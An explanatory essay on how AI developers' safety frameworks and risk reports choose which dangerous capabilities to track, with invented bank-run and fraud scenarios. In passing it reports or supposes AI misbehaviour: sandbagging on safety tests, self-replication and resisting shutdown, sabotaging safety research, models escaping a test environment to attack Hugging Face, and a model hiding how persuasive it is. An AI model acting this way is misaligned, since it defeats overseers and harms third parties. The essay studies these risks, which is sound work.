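# How the producers of AI threat assessments influence which dangerous capabilities are counted and prioritised

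## What is an AI threat assessment, and what does it mean for a threat to count?

An AI threat assessment is a document in which an organisation describes how advanced AI could cause serious harm, how serious each danger is and which dangers deserve attention first. Most organisations that write one publish new editions periodically. The assessments cover dangerous capabilities, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as an AI system's abilities to cause significant harm through intentional misuse or accident. In practice the term covers both what a model can do by itself, such as breaking into a computer network, and what it can help a person do, such as growing a pathogen.

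The producers of an AI threat assessment choose a few dangers to include. Their choice matters because companies test their models for those dangers and base their safeguards on the results.

### The documents and their producers

The producer of an assessment is the organisation that writes it. A developer is a company that builds advanced AI models. Many producers are also developers and assess their own models.

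Developers publish two main kinds of assessment. One is the safety framework, a standing policy in which a company names the severe risks it will test for and says what it will do if a model becomes capable enough to pose them. Companies revise these policies when they see fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since September 2023. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its policy on its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and is writing another, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

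The other kind is the periodic risk report, in which a developer applies its policy to its current models. Anthropic commits to producing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must give the company's criteria for choosing which threats to assess, the test results, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some that only its staff can use.

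Other producers have no model to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, irregularly publishes technical papers on risk management for its members and the wider industry. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models and report the results to officials and the public. The International AI Safety Report, produced by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has summarised the evidence for governments about once a year since January 2025. These documents inform policy, but they do not require a company to withhold a model. Developers decide whether to release a model mostly on the basis of their own frameworks, so including or omitting a threat has the most direct effect in those frameworks.

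### How safety frameworks came about

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies and Anthropic published the first. That October, the UK government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit it was hosting, and it listed possible practices to help readers compare them. These included setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific precautions at each threshold, and preparing to pause if the precautions were not ready. The government neither required nor endorsed any particular combination.

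OpenAI released its framework in December 2023 and did not change it until April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Google DeepMind released its own in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from companies including Meta, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver.

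Two jurisdictions have since based legal requirements on these voluntary documents (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). In the European Union, a developer whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is still unclear what would count as a violation.

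### Coverage, narrowing and two kinds of influence

Coverage, the set of threats that an assessment includes, varies a good deal. In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, eleven include biological weapons, and two, those of Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, include manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Narrowing is the loss of relevant threats from an assessment because of how its producer selects them. A short list does not prove narrowing, because a missing threat may be minor or the producer may address it elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, points out that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its usage rules and research on social impacts address others.

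A producer may narrow the range of threats it counts either because of its limits as an author or because of its interests as a developer. Any group of writers, whether a university panel or a company, knows some fields better than others, has only certain tests available, and inherits a list from the last edition. A developer also has a financial interest because it makes the product being assessed. If a model reaches the highest threshold in any tracked area, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop developing it further until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Setting a threshold for a threat could therefore cost the company money later. This interest need not always favour a shorter list, since a company may also gain from emphasising dangers that make its models look powerful.

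When a developer assesses its own models, the people who supply the expert judgment also have a commercial interest in the result. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether it is adequate. This arrangement makes it possible for commercial interest to shape the report, but does not prove that it has. A fair check on any particular omission is to ask whether a producer with nothing to sell would have left out the same thing.

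### Five steps at which a threat can drop out

In one invented threat, a small gang bets that a bank's share price will fall. It then uses an AI model to make a hundred thousand phone calls, each in a voice the customer trusts, warning that the bank will shut down tomorrow. Customers rush to withdraw their money, and a financially sound bank fails.

A developer has to make five decisions before it routinely tests its models for a threat, and it can drop the threat at any of them.

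The first is scope. OpenAI reserves its framework for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The failure of one regional bank might cost a few billion, which puts the threat out of scope. If the panic spreads to other banks, it may be back in. The answer depends on how far along the chain of consequences the producer chooses to look. It also depends on somebody having thought of the threat at all, and here the frameworks are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies came out near zero on commitments to look for risks not already known. (The scores reflect what companies wrote down; some may do more in practice.)

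Next the producer has to describe a threat model, a route from a capability to a harm that specifies who acts, by what means and with what result. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. For the bank, those might be imitating a voice, holding a persuasive conversation and running thousands of conversations at once. Identifying these capabilities takes someone who knows how deposit insurance works and what makes savers panic. Without that knowledge, a team of biologists and security engineers might write only "AI could destabilise the financial system", which is too vague to design a test from.

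The developer then has to decide how to measure the threat. It cannot start a real bank run to test whether its model could cause one. It could ask volunteers to manage play money and count how many the model frightens into withdrawing it, but it might reasonably decide that this reveals too little and leave the threat unassessed. Ease of measurement has also affected how a real threat is assessed. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could endanger international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess than in the other fields, and partly because faster AI research could bring on every other threat sooner.

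Measurement can also fail after an assessment includes a threat. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident about one unreleased model in its August 2026 Risk Report than in earlier reports, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

Suppose the play-money test works. The developer now needs a capability threshold, a described level at which it will require stronger safeguards. It might choose "the model can bring down a national bank with no human help" or "five people with the model can do what used to take fifty". A current model could meet the second description years before any model meets the first. If the developer chooses the first, the threat stays on its list and it runs its tests, but during those years the results don't trigger stronger safeguards. In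 April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels, to cover significant risks that may arise at lower levels. So far these exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for the risks from automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), while cyberattack and manipulation have only Critical Capability Levels.

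Last, testing for the threat requires a share of limited money and staff. Good tests need specialists, computing time and regular repair. If a company can maintain only three sets of tests and the bank run ranks fourth, someone will test for it once and not repeat the test. OpenAI also ranks threats within a category. It groups biological and chemical weapons together but gives priority to the biological tests, because the potential harm is greater, and uses their results as the indicator for both. It promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon, but if a model were more useful for making chemical weapons than biological ones, the biological results would understate the danger.

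Some of these steps are easier to see from outside than others. Readers can usually find some trace of a low-ranked threat in the published document and question its ranking, but they may find no trace of a threat that was excluded at the first step.

### Four degrees of counting

A threat that passes only some of these steps counts only partly. There are four degrees of counting, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains clear examples of the first three.

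A threat counts most fully when the developer measures it against a threshold. OpenAI does this for its three Tracked Categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before each release that its policy covers, staff run automated tests and send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. If the group finds that a model has reached the "High" threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release. At "Critical", it must also have them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model it placed at the Critical level, which required stronger safeguards.

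A threat can be under research without having a threshold. OpenAI has five Research Categories, including nuclear and radiological weapons and "sandbagging", which is a model's tendency to perform differently on safety tests than in real use. No level of nuclear knowledge automatically blocks a release in the way that a High score in biology does. The company commits instead to refining its threat models for these categories, developing better tests and sharing summaries of what it learns. A worrying result can still change how it handles a Tracked Category. If a model sandbags, for instance, the company must find a way to test it that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assume the worst plausible score.

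OpenAI names persuasion in its framework but does not count it, explaining that it does not meet the criteria for inclusion. It points instead to its ban on using its products for political manipulation and to its investigations of influence operations. These measures govern how people use a model. The framework would give OpenAI no grounds for delaying a new model, however persuasive it proved to be. The threat from the gang with the telephone calls would probably be treated the same way.

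At the fourth degree, a threat is absent from the framework. According to METR, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists biological threats and offensive cybersecurity in its framework but not automated AI research. Readers can't tell whether G42 considered including automated AI research and decided against it. Some frameworks also have no top degree. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, and the other three, from Naver, NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, can list a threat without setting a level of capability that would trigger a response.

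Checking only whether a document mentions a threat would miss most differences in how much the threat counts. In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons down to a research category and removed persuasion from the thresholds, yet the text still mentions all of them. How much a threat counts can also differ between documents from the same company. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, which does cover harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026).

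Two developers can also treat the same threat very differently. While OpenAI was slowing Astra's release over its cyber capabilities, Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August 2026 Risk Report. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), called the omission odd. He understood the argument that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough by itself, but thought Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

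## By what rules do AI developers choose which capabilities to track?

OpenAI and Anthropic treat cyberattacks differently partly because they choose threats by different rules. OpenAI has five tests and tracks only capabilities that pass all of them. Anthropic weighs several considerations together and deliberately keeps its list short. Both rules favour sudden, enormous harms over smaller, frequent ones, and both leave much to the judgement of the company's own staff.

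### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI added the tests to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A rewrite is under way, but in May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. To earn a place among the Tracked Categories, the risk from a capability must be:

- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
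- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or borrow tests of a model whose results closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches OpenAI's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, on the same scale, at the same cost and with the same people, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI;
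- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or that the harm becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The severity test is based on the worst plausible case in an area, not the typical one. Most cyberattacks cost far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, but cybersecurity passes because an attacker with a capable enough model might break into military or industrial systems. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

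The net-new test is easier to pass than its name suggests, because an old threat can qualify if it becomes available to new people. Chemical weapons are more than a century old, but it would be new for someone with only basic technical training to make one. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives such a person meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date lets OpenAI count small increases in danger that add up over several releases, which it might miss if it compared each model only with the one before.

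A rival's conduct can affect how strictly OpenAI guards against a threat it tracks. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, though it would keep tracking the threat. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

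OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It rates a model High in AI self-improvement if the model can help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category in 2025 because it feared a rapid acceleration in AI that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo.

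OpenAI's Research Categories are for capabilities that fall short of the five tests but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern what a model might do by itself. "Long-range autonomy" means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" covers a model that can copy itself, resist shutdown and get the resources to keep running. The last two are sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on safety tests, and undermining safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in their code. OpenAI puts some of these capabilities on the research list because it cannot yet measure them rigorously, and others because they do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against threats that do.

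### Anthropic's criteria

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out how the company ranks threats. It looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. AI must also clearly add to the danger beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create. Anthropic compares each scenario with history and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or mild, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would prepare it for others, and whether a threat would give early warning, since prevention matters more when the warning would come too late to act on.

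None of these criteria has a set threshold. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. At other times, its staff reason informally. This approach is flexible, but readers cannot repeat it to check whether it produces the same list. Anthropic discusses the criteria for each threat it selected, but not for the rejected threats in the appendix.

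It selected four:

- people with basic technical training using a model to obtain known chemical or biological weapons;
- better-funded teams using one to create new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more;
- a model with wide access inside an organisation sabotaging its work, for instance by altering the results of safety research, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely;
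- AI automating research so thoroughly that fast progress upsets the balance of power or brings on other AI threats sooner.

A threat can get onto this list through its effect on other threats. Sabotage of safety research, for example, might not hurt anybody directly. But if it made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe, which is enough to put it near the top. Anthropic also thinks that working on sabotage now will give it practice with problems it expects to face later.

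Anthropic limits its list to four because it believes that focusing on a few risks will produce stronger safeguards and better analysis than spreading its effort across many, and that much of the work will carry over to other risks. Some of it does. The company's classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, began with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to a wider range of uses as models improve. Threat analysis is harder to transfer, since knowing how a terrorist might grow a pathogen does not help explain how a bank run starts.

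Zvi accepts that concrete threat models are useful, but worries that a company will focus on the ones it has picked and ignore the rest. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic divided the sabotage threat, by then renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings", into eight pathways. The company argued that each was unlikely or that it could catch the problem in time. Zvi doubts that this rules out many other dangers. The safety staff had prepared for those eight pathways specifically, so they are not a fair sample of what might go wrong.

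### Cyberattacks, on one list and off the other

Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026 without adding a threat. As of 13 November, it still listed the July version as current and the August Risk Report as its latest.

The revisions did change how Anthropic describes the threats already on its list. Since May, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons has depended on whether a model can stand in for the few specialists such a project would need. Zvi thought this was a reasonable main scenario but was uneasy about tracking only that one. In July, Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research. A model now reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause.

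Cyberattacks are still missing, although Anthropic's October 2024 policy named cyber operations as a capability that would "require significant investigation", according to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The company has since done much of that investigation outside the Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched real AI-assisted attacks to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its *Threat intelligence report* (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to measure how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm.

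The August Risk Report also discusses cyberattacks throughout, although it has no chapter on them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, they drove more of its changes than anything else. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted on its own against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. Mainly because of these results, Anthropic raised its rating for a different threat, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal argument probably still supported the lower rating.

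Anthropic had already delayed the general release of a flagship model, Mythos 5, because of cyber risk, even though that threat was on neither its list of four nor its table of thresholds. Before release, its staff found that the model was much better than earlier ones at attacking computer systems. The company waited until it had stronger safeguards ready, then offered the public a version with broader blocking.

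This weakens any claim that developers ignore threats they leave off their lists. But Anthropic chose its delay, and no cyber threshold in its policy would have stopped it from choosing otherwise. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, already set out what the company had to do at a Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of testing its Astra model, it could not rule out that level.

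The two companies probably disagree here because they set different thresholds for severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and for harms that fundamentally destabilise global systems, and it gives no figure. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's. The attacks that Anthropic's staff have studied are usually smaller. In the threat intelligence report, they concluded that AI's ability to develop exploits at scale is a danger, but that the more pronounced risk comes from attackers moving faster and more widely, with fewer resources, at every stage. Neither company's rule is designed for this kind of harm, which builds up over many moderate attacks.

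### A fraud that fails both rules

Suppose criminals used AI to carry out two million scams in one year and stole $10,000 each time, for a total of $20 billion. Neither company would be likely to put this fraud on its list.

AI-enabled fraud does well on the first of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability. It is easy to see how criminals could use cloned voices and round-the-clock automated conversation to steal money. Fraud is old, but small gangs could not have run so many tailored conversations so cheaply in 2021, so the outcome could count as net new. A test for the capability might be possible, but it would be difficult to build.

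The fraud seems too small to meet the severity test. Its losses of $20 billion a year are a tenth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean. OpenAI does not specify a period for counting losses, and ten years of this fraud would reach $200 billion. But the last of the five tests suggests that the company has in mind single events or harms that nobody can stop. Each victim feels the loss at once, while the $20 billion accumulates over a year in which banks can delay suspicious transfers and police can make arrests. The fraud would not qualify for the Research Categories either, because they too are for capabilities that could lead to severe harm.

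Anthropic's criteria are kinder to it. AI's part in the crime is clear, and history supports the scenario, since fraud is common and costly. The fraud also does well on expected damage. Say that it has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a given year. Compare it with a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion and has a chance of one in a thousand in the same year:

- fraud: 0.9 × $20 billion = $18 billion
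- catastrophe: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The fraud scores nearly twice as high but would still be left off the list. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, and two million thefts would not destabilise the world. The early-warning criterion also counts against including the fraud, because banks would notice the losses within weeks and could respond as the problem grew, whereas a new pathogen might give no warning until it had spread.

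This ranking depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of the catastrophe were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, its expected damage would be $20 billion and it would rank first, and no available evidence could show which probability is right. The calculation also treats every dollar of damage alike, although a large economy can absorb $20 billion of theft a year and might never recover from a $10 trillion disaster that also killed millions of people. A careful developer could know all these numbers and still assign its best staff to the catastrophe risk.

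Both lists pick out the events that would be worst if they happened. That is a defensible purpose, but the example shows that neither list ranks threats by the harm they are likely to do. A minister or journalist who takes the lists as a guide to the most damaging uses of AI will underrate threats like this fraud.

### Who pays for the measurement

Of OpenAI's five tests, measurability gives the company the most influence over the result. Unlike severity, which depends on the outside world, measurability depends partly on how much anyone has spent trying to measure the risk.

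Researchers testing for the fraud would have to recruit volunteers, write realistic scams and find out whether success in a laboratory predicts losses at real banks. OpenAI's biological tests took similar work. Specialists wrote questions on five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, including how to solve laboratory problems. If automated results are unclear, the company can add laboratory studies or bring in outside evaluators. Until somebody pays for similar work on fraud, nobody can show that it meets the test for tracking.

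Read literally, the rule might let a risk qualify before suitable evaluations exist, because it covers those OpenAI "can construct or adopt". In practice, the company seems to want the evaluations first. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the revision, described the Tracked Categories as areas where the company already had mature evaluations.

The word "adopt" also allows OpenAI to use tests built by outsiders, such as a fraud test from a university or a government institute. But OpenAI would decide whether to use them, and under the framework its chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, is responsible for funding this work and makes the final decision on changes to the list. So the developer largely decides which risks to measure, and therefore which risks can qualify. It can keep a risk off the list without intending to, because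 a company that has already paid for good biological tests will find it cheaper to improve them than to start building fraud tests.

But a threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Without a test, a rule to stop at a certain level would either never take effect or take effect whenever a committee felt uneasy. The Research Categories are for threats that lack such a test. The Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews what the company has learned about these threats and considers whether the framework should change. For autonomous replication, the framework already names promotion to a Tracked Category as the likely response.

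The reply is stronger for some threats than for others. It applies only to threats that OpenAI already believes could cause severe harm, which leaves out the fraud. OpenAI also sets no deadline for moving a capability from one list to the other. For nuclear weapons, more money might not be enough, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and OpenAI says it cannot fully study their development outside a classified setting. Secrecy could therefore keep even a severe threat on the research list for years.

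Anthropic's criteria don't require a threat to be measurable, and they give higher priority to threats that are hard to detect early. Sabotage is on the list even though no single test could settle whether a model would commit it. Anthropic bases its argument about sabotage on many kinds of evidence, including how earlier models behaved, how well the current one can deceive its testers and what monitoring has found inside the company. Ease of measurement matters only at a later step, as one reason Anthropic evaluates AI research ahead of other fields.

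Anthropic has also had to decide what to do when its tests stop giving clear answers. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised not to rely on that judgement alone, and to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

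A company that works this way can keep examining a threat without a good test for it, but more then depends on how the company interprets its own evidence. Zvi expects frontier developers to apply their thresholds loosely. He thinks a developer would rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would act as though an obviously dangerous model had crossed a threshold even if it hadn't. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 fits the second, more cautious prediction.

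### Who approves the list

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and reviews proposed changes to the framework, but it can only recommend whether to adopt those changes. The chief executive or a designated deputy makes the decision, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can act without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. Every Risk Report must cover at least the four threats in the policy. Dropping one would need the board's approval, but the staff who draft a report can add a fifth if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer agree. Anthropic could therefore have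 given cyberattacks a chapter in August without changing its policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for advice, but neither needs an outside expert's agreement before it settles its list of capabilities to track. OpenAI draws, "where appropriate", on academics, independent specialists, the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. Anthropic collects criticism of each draft report from its own staff and usually from outside experts it trusts.

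AI developers also borrow from each other. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework helped inform the five tests, and notes that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped other companies would draw on its policy in writing their own. This borrowing spreads good practice quickly and saves smaller developers from starting from scratch, but it also makes agreement between companies weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all the frameworks that METR compared include biological weapons, but those are not all independent judgements. If the first few companies overlooked a threat, others may have left it out because they drew on those companies' frameworks.

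In August 2026 a dispute arose over who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. According to this account, OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share offering. A few weeks earlier, its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

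OpenAI rejected the story, with a spokesperson telling Constantin's publication, The Next Web, on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published this reply.

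Both accounts say that senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, but they conflict over whether those people still form a team. The answer affects which threats OpenAI is likely to notice. The three subjects the spokesperson named are the three Tracked Categories. Someone responsible for one of them has good reason to improve its tests and much less reason to look for a danger outside all three. Constantin was concerned that no single team now considers all the risks together. If OpenAI's description is right, looking beyond the three categories is presumably Jain's job.

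## What changes when the law, and not the developer, sets the list?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew up their first lists of dangerous capabilities voluntarily and could change them as they liked. Two sets of rules now limit that freedom. A developer that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess four named risks, and California's SB 53 defines the catastrophes that a large developer's framework must cover.

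OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows what difference this makes. OpenAI tracked the capability in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and listed it again in 2026, in a document it wrote to comply with the two laws. The law put persuasion back on a published list, but OpenAI has still not published any level at which a model would be too persuasive to release.

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, "model autonomy" and persuasion. Its concern about persuasion was mainly that AI would make it cheap. Changing someone's mind usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast. A model that can persuade at a given level can turn out material of that quality for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could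 match:

- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect an election.
- Critical: content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it had to stop developing any model that still scored Critical. The category also included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away secrets or access.

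Even this version would have done little about ordinary crime. OpenAI expected a Medium model to help significantly with typical scams, much like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. The invented gang in the bank-run example needs roughly that workforce for its hundred thousand phone calls, and the framework would have let OpenAI release such a model. OpenAI had to test for persuasion because the framework tracked it, but the rule blocked only models far more persuasive than an ordinary caller. OpenAI called all its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

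### Why OpenAI dropped it

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that the framework is for severe harms, as OpenAI defines them, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It also said that many of the problems persuasion raises need a remedy from society as a whole. OpenAI pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a standard for recording where images and other media come from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It promised to keep studying, outside the framework, how persuasive its models are, including their effect on users' emotional well-being.

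OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed to meet. Its wording suggests the criterion was severity. That is hard to reconcile with its 2023 description of a Critical model as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI may have come to think that such a model was unlikely, or that the old levels were badly drawn, but it did not explain the change.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found only one criterion that would technically exclude persuasion, the requirement that a harm be immediate or irremediable. He thought this requirement was reasonable, since harms that people can deal with after they start are good candidates for exclusion. But he thought persuasion could keep people from correcting the harm it causes. People persuaded by a model may not want to stop it, and a model at the old Critical level could convince its users that it was nowhere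 near that level. He also complained that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, which would have committed the company to working on tests.

Zvi's argument is most convincing near the top of the 2023 scale. If a propagandist uses a model rated Medium, journalists, political opponents and social media companies can still expose and answer the campaign. But Zvi believes the trouble starts well below Critical, and a company that has stopped grading its models has no agreed way to tell how close they are to that point.

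Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply seeking revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion can be gravely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. A rule that measures severity by national totals could overlook such harms. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might downgrade risks just as their models began to approach them.

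A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, defended the decision. He thought OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack or a hacked computer network. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbot conversations led people to question conspiracy theories. A high score on a persuasion test therefore does not by itself show that a model is dangerous, although the same is true of a high score in biology.

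### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and gave harmful manipulation a Critical Capability Level, the company's threshold for severe harm. A model reaches the level if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the addition as putting the company's earlier research on manipulation into practice.

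Google DeepMind shared some of OpenAI's premises. It expected harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm from other threats, and it thought society had workable defences. But it kept manipulation on its list and used these points to decide how much protection the threat required. It recommended only Security Level 2 on the research organisation RAND's scale for how well a company guards its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It argued that anything that slowed innovation a great deal would be disproportionate.

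In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security recommendation for manipulation, CBRN and cyberattacks to Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and against attackers who do not work for a government. It did not change the manipulation threshold, which it still labelled "exploratory" and warned it might change substantially. The April edition was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

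The threshold led to tests. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reported that, when Google DeepMind announced the threshold, a representative said the company had developed new evaluations with human participants. A study that Google DeepMind (2026) described the following March shows how such a test can work. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assigned them to use no AI or to talk to a model under either "explicit" or "non-explicit" steering. Afterwards they measured the attitudes again and looked at what the participants did. They studied both the model's efficacy, or how well manipulation worked, and its propensity to attempt it.

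Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a pre-release assessment of manipulation. Google distinguished "process harms", in which a model bypasses a person's reasoning, from "outcome harms", the resulting damage to people or society. It assessed only outcome harms, and only in the high-risk areas that its own experts judged least remote. Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than the comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the critical level.

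This shows that a developer can test for manipulation before release, though the tests may not predict much about an election or a bank run, where people also talk to each other and hear opposing views. Google still thought the evidence was good enough to use in a release decision.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen pages on manipulation, including a section on independent outside testing. The company's summary, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, names three thresholds that Google could not rule out the model approaching before safeguards: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade oversight. Manipulation is not among them, and the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse accordingly has sections on cyberattacks and CBRN but none on manipulation.

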